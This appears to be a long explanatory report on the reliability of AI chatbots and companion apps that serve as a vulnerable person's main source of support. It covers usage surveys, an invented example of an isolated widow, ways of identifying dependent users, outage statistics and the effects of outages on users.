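# Reliability of AI systems that are a vulnerable person's main source of support

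## When an AI system becomes someone's main support

People talk to AI systems about loneliness, illness, grief and ordinary decisions. For some, an AI system is their main source of support, meaning they turn to it first for comfort, advice or help. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, describes "AI companionship" as an umbrella term for simulated relationships with chatbots, including personal advice, emotional support and role-play.

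To be reliable, an AI system that is someone's main support must reply when the person needs it, give decent replies, and still be available next month in a form the person recognises. When it fails at one of these, most users can ask a friend or wait, but the failure is harder on a user who has no friend to ask.

### Systems that end up in the role

Some companies sell products for this purpose. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are companion apps, in which the user has an ongoing relationship with an artificial character. *Playing Games with My Heart* quotes app-store descriptions in which one maker offers a "romantic partner or mentor" and another offers "support, companionship, solace". ElliQ is a robot for older adults that gives reminders about medication, exercise and keeping in touch with other people. Its maker claims an average of 50 interactions a day per user, according to Axios'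 *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. Mental-health chatbots and automated check-in calls are also in this category.

Most people who use AI socially, however, use something that nobody designed as a companion. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, 19.7% named a dedicated app, and the rest named an assistant inside a social platform. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a similar split in Britain: 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used AI made for companionship. (These are shares of the people who reported some companionship use, as the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first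 Frontier AI Trends Report* makes clear, and not shares of the public.)

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say that companion-like use of their products is rare, Axios reports. Even if they are right, it could still involve many people. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, and if only one in a thousand of them relied on it as a main source of support, that would be more than 800,000 people.

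People seem to come to rely on a general assistant mostly because it is convenient, including at night when friends are asleep. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that people trust friends, experts and online search more than chatbots for advice on personal relationships. They suggest that people may still choose a source they trust well enough and can reach at once over a better one that takes effort to reach. This is conjecture, since they asked about trust and not about choices, but it fits what users write about themselves. In the online discussions behind *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), many people described turning to AI when they were isolated or when the support they already had felt insufficient.

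Habit probably also helps make an AI someone's main support, and there is some experimental evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy with a model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They measured reliance by whether people felt like taking their problems to the AI outside the set conversations, and whether they followed its advice or used what it had told them. People in the emotional conversations scored about 7 points higher than the policy group in the first week and about 10 points higher in the fourth. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because personal advice is easier to act on than a policy debate. But the gap widened over the four weeks, and the participants had not chosen their topics.

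The products have also moved towards this role. The same researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion and signalling personal investment in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Some users object to the suggestion that they drifted into relying on an AI companion. Sara Megan Kay, who found Replika in 2021 after years of not getting what she needed from the people in her life, told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid." Her objection seems fair, but a person can know that a companion is software without knowing how often the software fails or what happens when it does.

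### Comfort, advice and noticing

Anyone who is another person's main support has at least three jobs. They comfort the person, so that he or she feels better or less alone. They give advice to help the person decide what to do. They also notice when something is wrong, even if the person has not mentioned it or has stopped talking altogether. These jobs should be considered separately because an AI system may do one well and another not at all.

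Research on AI support mostly concerns comfort and advice. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China and built a scale for four kinds of support people get from AI. Two are forms of comfort (emotional support and companionship), and two are roughly advice (information and instrumental, or practical, help). None of the four corresponds to noticing, and neither does any of the five kinds of chatbot use that Enock and Margetts asked about.

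Doreen, an invented example, is a 74-year-old widow who lives alone. Her son is abroad and rings every month or so. Since a hip operation, she has talked to a general-purpose chatbot on her tablet most evenings, and she asks it about anything that worries her.

Suppose first that the AI system fails to provide comfort. Doreen wakes at three in the morning, frightened, as she often has since her husband died, and the app shows an error message. She has a bad night, perhaps a very bad one, but she knows the app is down, and it may be working again by breakfast.

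Now suppose the service is working and Doreen has a cold. She asks whether she can take a decongestant with her blood pressure tablets, and the service replies that she can. Some decongestants raise blood pressure, so a pharmacist would have asked which one she meant and probably suggested something else. Doreen does not know that the answer was inadequate, and she has no neighbour with her who might have told her to ring the pharmacy first.

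Finally, suppose Doreen falls in the bathroom and cannot reach the tablet. A friend who was used to hearing from her every evening would ring the next day and, getting no answer, send somebody round. The chatbot only responds to messages, so it does nothing when she sends none. The software runs perfectly throughout, and the operator's monitoring shows a healthy service. Nobody built the system to notice when a user goes silent, and it makes little difference to Doreen that this feature was missing rather than broken.

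### Why having nobody else changes the problem

Engineers call a component a single point of failure when its failure alone would stop the whole system. The social equivalent is a sole point of contact, a main source of support with no working alternative. Doreen's chatbot is one, so when it fails, she reaches nobody else and nobody else notices.

Even an unreliable alternative can greatly reduce how often a person is left without support. Suppose the chatbot is unavailable 1% of the time and Doreen's sister fails to pick up the phone 30% of the time. If the two failures are independent, Doreen reaches neither on 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% of her attempts, rather than 1%. If Doreen had no sister to call, the operator would have to cut the chatbot's downtime by 70% to achieve the same reduction.

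The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the chatbot and Doreen's sister fail independently. If Doreen reaches both through the same broadband connection, one dead router cuts her off from both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. But the calculation also understates the sister's value, because it counts her only as somebody who answers, when she can also contradict bad advice and wonder why Doreen has gone quiet.

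The harm depends on what the fault is, how long it lasts and whether anyone else is there. A ten-minute interruption on a calm afternoon does Doreen almost no harm, but after a fall every additional hour matters. With the decongestant, duration hardly matters, because one reply is enough to do the damage even if the operator corrects the model a minute later.

### Three classes of failure

The most obvious failure is an outage, when some or all users get no reply to their messages. Users generally recognise it as a fault, and it can distress them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that during one Character.AI outage, posting on the app's Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times its hourly average.

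In another class of failure, the system replies, but the reply is wrong, harmful, irrelevant, or a bare refusal. By the usual technical measures, the service is still up because it received the message and returned text in two seconds.

The remaining class is lasting change or closure. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to earlier versions, including GPT-4o, which many users had preferred for its more human-like manner. Cheong, Chen and colleagues, in *Emotional Reliance on AI*, quote one user's reaction: "I lost my only friend overnight." A participant in their workshop pointed out that the company behind a chatbot can shut it down at any time. Unlike an outage, a lasting change or closure will not be repaired. The operator considers a replacement like this a finished release, and engineers watching for faults may have nothing to fix.

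Operators already have standard terms for measuring failure, and these fit the three classes unevenly. Availability is the share of time in which the service works, usually given as a percentage:

availability = working time ÷ (working time + downtime)

A system with 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, or nearly nine hours in a year. The percentage is the same whether the year's downtime comes as a hundred five-minute interruptions, which Doreen might barely notice, or as one whole night without an answer.

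Mean time to resolve, the average time from the start of an incident to its end, captures some of this difference. But an average can be far from the length of any actual incident. Nine incidents of ten minutes and one of ten hours have a mean of 69 minutes. The figure also depends on when staff start counting. If they count from when they discover a fault, one that ran undetected for a week can be recorded as a half-hour incident.

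Both measures include a fault only if somebody recognises it. A silent failure, like the reassuring answer about the decongestant, is one that neither the operator's monitoring nor the user recognises, so it affects neither recorded downtime nor the mean time to resolve. Other people around the user may spot it, but a user whose sole point of contact is the AI system has nobody else to do so. The system can therefore have an excellent availability figure despite any number of silent failures.

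### How many people rely on AI this way

Nobody knows how many people are in Doreen's position. Surveys have instead measured how many people use AI for support at all.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that 33% of 2,028 British participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Of the full sample, 8% did so weekly and 4%, only about 80 people, did so daily. The same participants took part in the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, and they answered the question before it began. The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had signed up for a study that involved conversations with an AI. People who disliked that idea presumably stayed away, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

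The best recent source on younger people is a study that the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published in November 2026. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Исследование* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Век. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers stress that they cannot tell which leads to the other.

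About 93% of these young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. A further 4% had close digital ties but no friend they met in person, leaving roughly 3% with no close friend of any kind. People with no such friendships stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. To estimate how many young people rely solely on AI, we would need to know how many of that small friendless group are among the third who use AI as a companion, and even that would not account for support from parents and other relatives.

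Neither the Institute's survey nor Gallup's measures whether people rely solely on AI for support. Both would count Doreen as a user, but they would also count a student who chats to an AI every night and has breakfast with three flatmates.

Figures from other surveys vary widely with the wording. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of weekly chatbot users, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, seek personal or emotional support from chatbots at least occasionally. At the high end, a survey that Axios describes found that nearly 80% of Americans and Britons aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship. In the same research, however, fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with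 an AI system, and that was the highest rate of any age group. Many people who have tried chatbots for companionship are therefore not attached to them, and those who are may still have other support.

The closest thing to evidence on people who lack other support comes from Wang-Sun and colleagues, who sorted their respondents into five groups by the kinds of support they drew from AI. The 378 people who drew the most emotional support and companionship from AI also reported receiving the least support in real life, averaging 1.76, against 3.58 among those who drew least from AI. This is consistent with people who have little support turning to AI to make up for it. But the same group also reported the least need for support, which is odd for people who lack it, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how people use a rating scale. The researchers ran no correlation analysis and offer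 the pattern only as an indication.

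## Finding out who depends on the system

An operator cannot learn from general surveys how many of its own users are in Doreen's position, or which ones, so it has to find out for itself. It should do this first, because almost every later decision depends on the answer. For example, a night without service is a nuisance if nearly all the users have friends to ring, but a safety problem if a few hundred of them have nobody.

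To find out who depends on the system, an operator can ask people when they sign up, give them a short questionnaire, look at how they use the service, or use software to analyze what they write. Only the first two methods directly address whether a user has anyone else for support, and they are also the only two the user knows about.

### Asking people directly

An operator can learn most of what it needs by asking users two questions: "If this service stopped working tonight, who would you talk to instead?" and "If you went quiet for two days, who would notice?" Doreen might answer "my son" to the first, meaning she could turn to him for comfort and advice, but "nobody" to the second. The operator would then know that a fall could leave her on the bathroom floor for days.

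Few people already depend on a system when they sign up for it, so asking only then is not enough. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary of their conversations for four weeks. Most of the 18 had started with work, coursework or planning and moved on to personal matters without deciding to. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening", one said of the change. At sign-up, someone like this would truthfully have said that he wanted help with emails. The operator therefore needs to repeat the questions, perhaps every few months and whenever someone's use changes sharply.

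The same interviews show why the wording of the question matters. Most participants used the chatbot to fill gaps in their other support, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to take to a friend. But one woman relied mainly on a bot to talk through her feelings, and told the researchers, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". She had friends and family but kept things from them because she thought people tire of someone who is always complaining. Asking whom she would actually talk to might have revealed her reliance on the bot, which a question about whether she had friends would have missed.

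Of the studies of how dependence develops, this one best distinguishes heavy use from having nobody else to rely on, because the researchers asked what other support each person had. But the study is very small, and the researchers excluded anyone in acute distress, so it cannot show how common either situation is.

Some people will not answer honestly when asked whether they depend on the system, because they are embarrassed or suspect that the operator will restrict their access. The privacy risk is moderate. Users know what they have disclosed, but a list of people who live alone and would not be missed for two days would be useful to a fraudster. The operator should ask openly, explain what the answers are for, and let people skip questions. It should not have the chatbot work the questions into ordinary conversation. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues told chatbots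 about diagnoses and trauma partly because the exchange felt private, although the American confidentiality rules that bind clinicians do not cover it.

### Scales of contact, loneliness and dependence

A validated scale gives answers that the operator can compare between users and over time. For social contact, one good candidate is the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, or LSNS-6. It asks three things about relatives and then the same three about friends:

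- how many the person sees or hears from at least once a month
- how many the person feels close enough to that he or she could call on them for help
- how many the person feels at ease talking to about private matters

*Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a Japanese survey, scores "none" as 0 points, "one" as 1, "two" as 2, "three or four" as 3, "five to eight" as 4 and "nine or more" as 5. Totals run from 0 to 30, and a total below 12 indicates social isolation. That is an average of fewer than two people per question. The relatives and friends halves also have separate cut-offs, each below 6, according to the *Supplemental Information* in PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of standard research measures.

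*Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that the scale's developers chose the cut-off to identify a lack of redundancy in relationships. Engineers look for the same lack of redundancy when they search for a single point of failure, so the cut-off is well suited to finding people who depend on the system.

Still, the total can mislead. Doreen, whose only regular contact is her son abroad, scores at most 3. So does a woman whose only contact is a daughter next door who looks in every morning and would find her within a day of a fall. The scale counts monthly and daily contact alike, so it can't show how soon anyone would notice a problem. Conversely, a man who hears from nine relatives and nine friends every month, and could ask one of each for help, scores 12 and passes, even if he couldn't discuss a private matter with any of them. An operator should look at the separate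 answers as well as the total, and add the question about who would notice.

The developers had older adults in mind, and the PhenX Toolkit lists the scale for people aged 65 and over, so a service for teenagers cannot assume that 12 is the right cut-off for its users. Researchers have to complete a short permission form before using the scale.

Loneliness is a feeling about one's relationships, so it needs to be measured separately from how many a person has, as the Japanese survey did. A common short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale has questions about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. Someone with a spouse and a busy office can score high on it. A contented recluse can score low, even though they would lie undiscovered after a fall.

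Researchers have also written scales of dependence on AI, but a high score may not mean that the AI is a person's main source of support. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale that covers emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. People who scored higher also tended to report that the AI helped them flourish (a correlation of 0.53), so a high score doesn't by itself mean that someone has a problem. It also doesn't show whether the person has other support. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared items from several dependence scales with young adults' own sense of relying too much on chatbots. The items include always needing chatbots to be available and feeling anxious or upset without them. Very few of these young adults used chatbots for companionship, so someone who relies on chatbots only for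 coursework could presumably agree with both items.

Dependence scales help predict who will be upset by an outage or a change of model, but the operator needs the Lubben questions to find out who will have to cope with it alone.

### Patterns of use

Every operator already has logs that show how often someone writes, for how long, at what hours, and perhaps how many times the person tried to reconnect during the last outage. Using them takes no effort from the user and does not require anyone to read a message, but it still affects users' privacy. Times alone can reveal insomnia, unemployment or a break-up, and few users expect anyone to study them for that.

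Logs are a good way to find heavy users, but research on teenagers suggests that these users often have other people to turn to.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". They used a language model and then manual review to narrow 6,133 posts to 318 by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They compared these posts with six standard components of behavioural addiction, which include withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of life. In 18.9% of the posts, the writer was frustrated at being unable to cut down, and in 12.6% the app came before everything else. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week.

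Only 24 posts, or 7.6%, gave loneliness or isolation as a reason for using the app. That is probably an undercount, since nobody asked the writers whether they had friends, and many wrote only to ask for help with stopping. Even so, many of these teenagers had people around them. They wrote about friends they were ignoring, parents who were worried, or classes they were skipping.

Heavy use and isolation are still connected, and the connection can change over time. A teenager who has company in September may be much more isolated by spring. In another 24 posts, writers described losing relationships or becoming more isolated through using the app. In 18, use fell once the writer had made friends, started a relationship or found other things to do.

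*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a later study, covered more services. The researchers started from 260 Reddit communities and analysed 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. They identify dependence less by how much someone uses a chatbot than by what that use displaces. One user wrote that turning to the chatbot nearly every day was cutting into sleep, homework and time with other people. An operator can find late-night sessions in its logs, but it can't see there whether a user's friends have stopped calling. The researchers did not estimate how common any of this is or sort writers by whether they had other support.

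*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026), another study of Reddit posts, leaves the same gap. It covers two forums about chatbot addiction and the dangers of AI. Trouble with self-control was the largest theme, at 38.57% of classified posts. The researchers could not tell whether chatbot use was causing people's distress, helping them cope with it, or making an existing problem worse.

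Logs also make it easy to overlook people who depend on a chatbot but spend little time with it. Doreen talks to hers for perhaps half an hour on most evenings, so she looks like a casual user compared with a teenager who spends 89 hours a week on one.

### Software that reads the conversations

An operator could run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over every conversation to look for signs of dependence. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested how well this might work on chats that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or weakens a person's own judgement. They listed possible harms separately so they could check how often the behaviours and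 harms occurred together.

Three to five people labelled each transcript. At least one of the 14 signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the 114 transcripts, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five transcripts contained about 61% of the labelled messages. Visible harm linked to the AI appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%), so most people who showed a sign of overreliance showed no such harm, at least in the chats they donated. The most widespread sign was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is roughly the purpose of a companion app.

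The researchers then tested whether three open-source language models could detect each behaviour. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up passed their threshold on a score that combined the share of true cases caught with the share of flags that were correct. Claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable were among the easiest to detect.

One of the two failures matters a great deal here. No model found any cases of "no need to talk to others", the label for people who say that the AI has reduced their wish for human company. The data contained only five cases, so a detector trained on more examples might do better. Even then, the label would not cover Doreen, who still wants company but no longer has it. She may never mention this, since she has little reason to tell a chatbot every evening that nobody else has rung.

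One participant came closer to giving the kind of evidence an operator would want. She wrote that she was sad to be talking to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else to turn to. But she had a boyfriend at the time and was afraid of losing him. Her message was good evidence that she was lonely, but not that nobody would notice if she disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that identifying when AI displaces human relationships may require evidence from outside the chat, including what users report about their lives and their other support.

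This method intrudes the most on privacy. The operator has to process every user's most intimate conversations to find a small minority, and those conversations include details about partners and relatives who never agreed to this. The operator could also use the resulting label for other purposes, such as identifying who is least likely to cancel a subscription. If an operator does this, it should tell users, run the classifier on its own machines, store the label without the extracts behind it, delete the label after a set period, and deny the marketing department access to it.

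### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1% of a service's 100,000 users depend solely on it. The operator has a detector that flags 80% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Both rates are invented, and they are optimistic for something this hard to observe.

| | Depend solely on the service | Have somebody else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
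| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 people flagged, 800 (14%) are truly dependent. The other 86% have somebody else to rely on. The detector is not especially bad, but people who aren't dependent outnumber those who are by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the dependent people.

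An operator can easily overlook this because detectors look much better in testing. Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on sets in which one message in five was a true case, and they warn against reading the results as precision in real use. If one person in five were dependent, the detector in this example, unchanged, would be correct for about 80% of the people it flagged.

The 1% is also a guess. If the true share were 0.1%, fewer than 2% of those flagged would be dependent. If it were 5%, about 46% would be. An operator can get a better estimate of the share by asking a random sample of users the direct questions before it builds a detector.

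A second check helps a good deal. Suppose the operator asks all 5,750 people who else they have, everyone replies, and nine in ten answers are right among both dependent and non-dependent people. The shorter list then has 720 people who are dependent and 495 who are not, so 59% of it is correct. The check also misses another 80 dependent people, which brings the total missed to 280. Some people will ignore the question, and the operator should not take their silence to mean that they are fine.

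### What to do with the list

Any measure should be judged by how it affects the 4,950 people who did not need it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require more evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response. They point out that a false alarm can disrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive, and that the person may have few others.

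Some measures are safe to apply to everyone flagged, because at worst someone with plenty of friends gets an unnecessary message. The operator can ask the follow-up questions, show people how to reach other kinds of help, warn them early of planned changes, and keep them out of experiments with new models. It can also invite them to name a person to contact if they stop using the system.

Other measures need a further check, by which a person confirms the situation with the user, or at least the user's own answers do. These include limiting someone's hours, making the companion colder or steering it away from personal subjects, having staff read past conversations, and contacting a relative. Ringing Doreen's son might be a kindness if she has agreed to it. The same call to one of the 4,950 could inform a husband that his wife confides in a chatbot every night. (A message that suggests immediate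 danger to life is a different matter, and the operator should act on that message whether or not the person is on any list.)

The 200 people the detector missed are as alone as the 800 it found. An operator should therefore use the list only to add protection, never to justify giving less to users who aren't on it. It should give all 100,000 users any safeguard that is easy to provide and harmless, such as early warning of a change.

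## When the service goes down or stops answering

The large AI services are down for a few hours in a typical month. Most users can tolerate this, but an operator whose users include people like Doreen needs to know how often the service will fail to answer them, why, and how that affects them.

### How often it happens

Most of the figures come from status pages, where operators record their own incidents. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted up to the end of August 2024. These data are old, but they include a companion app, Character.AI, which the newer figures do not.

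Between October 2023 and August 2024, Character.AI averaged 99.59% availability. It had no outage on about 91% of days, but on roughly six days availability fell below 90%, the equivalent of more than 2.4 hours of full outage in a day.

The median time to resolve an incident was 1 hour, but the mean was 3.95 hours because a few incidents lasted much longer. Incidents of more than a day made up 5.71% of the total, but this is probably two incidents out of 35, so the exact rate is not a reliable basis for planning. Resolution time also includes the period when staff check that a fix has held. This check took up 83% of Character.AI's resolution time, and many users could presumably talk to their characters again during it.

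In another respect the availability figures flatter the service. Status pages distinguish a major outage, which hits most users, from a partial one, which hits relatively few. Operators such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as only 30% of a minute:

scaled outage minutes = major outage minutes + (0.3 × partial outage minutes)

Character.AI recorded 3,351 minutes of outage of both kinds, which the formula reduces to 1,878. Without the discount, its availability would have been 99.27%. The discount makes sense for describing the average user, but if Doreen is in the affected group, she gets no reply at all.

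Availability has not obviously improved since then. On 4 September 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gave the operators' own figures for the previous 90 days. The table compares them with the older ones and converts each percentage into downtime over 90 days.

| Service | Period | Availability | Time lost per 90 days | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Character.AI | October 2023 to August 2024 | 99.59% | 8.9 hours | Chu and colleagues |
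| ChatGPT | February 2023 to August 2024 | 99.66% | 7.3 hours | Chu and colleagues |
| Claude | July 2023 to August 2024 | 99.84% | 3.5 hours | Chu and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 90 days to early September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours | Notebookcheck |
| claude.ai | 90 days to early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 hours | Notebookcheck |

The 2026 figures cover such a short period that one bad week could change them considerably. They are also averages across all models and subscription levels. If the operators still count partial outages at less than their full length, some users lost more time than the table shows.

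A small companion app usually rents its model from one of these companies through an API, a connection that lets other firms' software use the model. Over the same 90 days, OpenAI's API was up 99.94% of the time, more than ChatGPT, and Anthropic's was up 99.5%. The app's own servers can also fail. If they are up 99.9% of the time and the model is up 99.5%, the app works about 99.4% of the time, assuming the two fail independently.

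Complaints from users have risen too. The analytics company Ookla studied American reports to Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, and ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises the results. Ookla counted a "high-signal" disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four major AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

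These numbers are decent evidence that Claude's users experienced more disruption as the service grew, but poor evidence that Claude was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. A service that draws few complaints on an ordinary day can easily reach ten times its median, while ChatGPT needs far more reports to do so. ChatGPT had the largest single burst of reports among the four apps, about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

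In the older data, incidents at all the services peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. In Britain that is 4 p.m. to midnight, when many people who live alone want company. Errors also happen at night. Anthropic's status page (2026) records errors across several Claude models on 24 August 2026, from 12:50 until after 3:30 a.m. New York time. Anyone there who woke up frightened at three, as Doreen often does, might have got an error message.

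### Three services down at once

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok had outages that overlapped for 93 minutes. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records. Problems with Claude and Grok began within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. New York time. ChatGPT's began at 10:43, and all three services were back by 1:07 p.m. Notebookcheck puts the start of ChatGPT's incident 15 minutes later, which would shorten the overlap to 78 minutes. Google's Gemini had no official outage, although some of its users reported trouble.

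An overlap this long would be very surprising if the services failed independently. At the downtime rates on their status pages, ChatGPT and Claude would then both be down 0.0036 × 0.006, or about 0.002%, of the time, which is less than three minutes in 90 days. The overlap that morning was about thirty times as long. This calculation is crude because failures cluster in working hours, which would cause some overlap by itself, and a single morning's overlap could also be a coincidence.

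Nobody has established a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic infrastructure problems, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", which invites speculation about who else uses the centre, but no company has linked the incidents. Many press reports pointed to a fault in one of Microsoft's data-centre regions, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that day in Microsoft's public incident history.

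Chu and colleagues found no correlation between different companies' outages in their data, and suggested that users could keep a second service as a backup. After September 2026 that looks too optimistic, and an operator choosing a backup provider has to ask what the two services share. Ordinary users can hardly find this out. Anyone who gave up on ChatGPT that morning and tried Claude would probably have seen a second error message, and might reasonably have concluded that the fault was in their own device or connection.

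### Why services fail

Microsoft runs large AI models as a cloud service for other businesses, and its staff have published two studies of its internal incident records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers June 2020 to February 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. Neither study is about a companion app, but many such apps run on rented models of this kind.

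Worn-out or broken equipment causes only a minority of incidents. In the earlier study, infrastructure problems, including faulty processors, networks and storage, made up 27.2% of the causes. Wrong or missing settings accounted for 24.5%, bugs in the code for 21.5%, and operating mistakes by staff for 12.7%. Nearly 59% of serious incidents therefore started with the company's own settings, software or staff. In one case, engineers doing maintenance had configured far fewer running copies of a model than the service needed. (The remaining 14.1% came from customers who used the service incorrectly.)

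Ranganathan and colleagues sorted incidents by the part of the system that failed. About 60% occurred in the inference engine, the software that loads the model and produces its replies. Of those, about 40% were timeouts, in which a reply took longer than some part of the system allowed, and 29% came from running out of memory or other resources. Many of these failures appeared under heavy load. This is a problem for a support service, because people may well write in the greatest numbers when something upsets many of them at once, such as a disaster in the news or a storm.

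Microsoft's monitors also missed many faults. In the 2025 study, automatic checks caught about 74% of the serious incidents before a customer reported them. In the earlier study, people reported 38.3% of AI service incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues say this was partly because engineers had adapted the monitoring from older kinds of service, and because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

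A company that sells to businesses can rely on its customers to report faults, because they have engineers monitoring the service. An operator whose users are isolated can rely less on such reports. Doreen would not know where to report a fault, and she may assume that she caused it by pressing something.

Ranganathan and colleagues found that faults could go unnoticed for longer on endpoints (addresses to which software sends its requests) with little traffic. If an alarm goes off at 100 errors an hour, and only 60 people write in that hour, once each, every request can fail without setting it off. A specialised service for isolated older people is likely to be in this position at three in the morning.

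Repairs can take far longer than the one-hour median on a status page suggests. In May 2025, a quarter of Microsoft's serious incidents took more than about 49 hours from onset to mitigation. These incidents did not necessarily cut off every user, since about 96% of the incidents in the study affected a single endpoint. In nearly half of all cases, staff only monitored the fault, often because it was clearing by itself. But a small app that depends on the affected endpoint could still lose service.

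### Silence that status pages miss

Suppose Doreen sends a message one evening and gets no reply. She rings her son, who checks the operator's status page. It shows that everything is working, but it could easily be wrong.

A status page may report an outage late. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, which Chu and colleagues reconstructed, complaints on Downdetector began to climb at about 17:30 UTC, and OpenAI began investigating at 17:56. Its engineers found the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later, and declared the incident over at 20:56. Complaints also came before the official entries on 3 September 2026. Status pages can fail too. On 14 August 2026, an invalid security certificate kept some users from reaching Anthropic's status page, and about three hours passed between the company's first notice and its report that the problem was over.

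Or Doreen's message may have timed out. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests in which the user-facing part of the system timed out before the part behind it finished the reply. The user saw an error, but one of the operator's logs recorded a success. For one business customer, 2.72% of requests timed out in February 2025. At that rate, a person who sent 40 messages in an evening would lose about one on average. After Microsoft changed how it kept connections open, the rate fell to 0.47% in March.

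Many services also cap how many messages a person can send in a given period. Of all the causes of silence, this one is the most likely to happen when Doreen most needs a reply, because she writes more on bad nights. When she reaches the cap, the software is working as designed, so nobody records an incident, and an operator that treats the cap as a billing matter may never count these interruptions.

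Lost logins are similar. Anthropic reported sign-in problems that affected many people on 16 and 24 August 2026, but no status page shows that one woman has forgotten her password, or that the service sends its login code to a phone number she no longer has. According to ICTbusiness, Ookla's analysts now list login systems and limits on demand among the places where AI services fail, and say these failures can all look like a single outage to the user.

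Finally, Doreen's router may have failed, or her tablet's battery may have died. Her messages then never reach the operator. It sees only that she has not written, as it would if she were asleep or staying with her sister.

These causes can easily add up to more than the official downtime. Suppose the service is available 99.4% of the time, Doreen's home connection works 99.5% of the time, and a cap or login problem blocks 1% of her attempts. The last two figures are invented. If the three are independent, she gets through on 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.99, or 97.9%, of her attempts. She fails about once in every 48 tries, and outages on the status page account for less than a third of those failures.

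### What an outage does to people

The best-known evidence comes from the Character.AI outage of 10 June 2025. The UK AI Security Institute studied the app's Reddit forum, which has about 2.5 million users and normally had about 33 posts an hour. During the outage, the rate rose thirtyfold, which implies roughly 1,000 posts an hour. Across outages, many posts described what the Institute calls symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. People also reported losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

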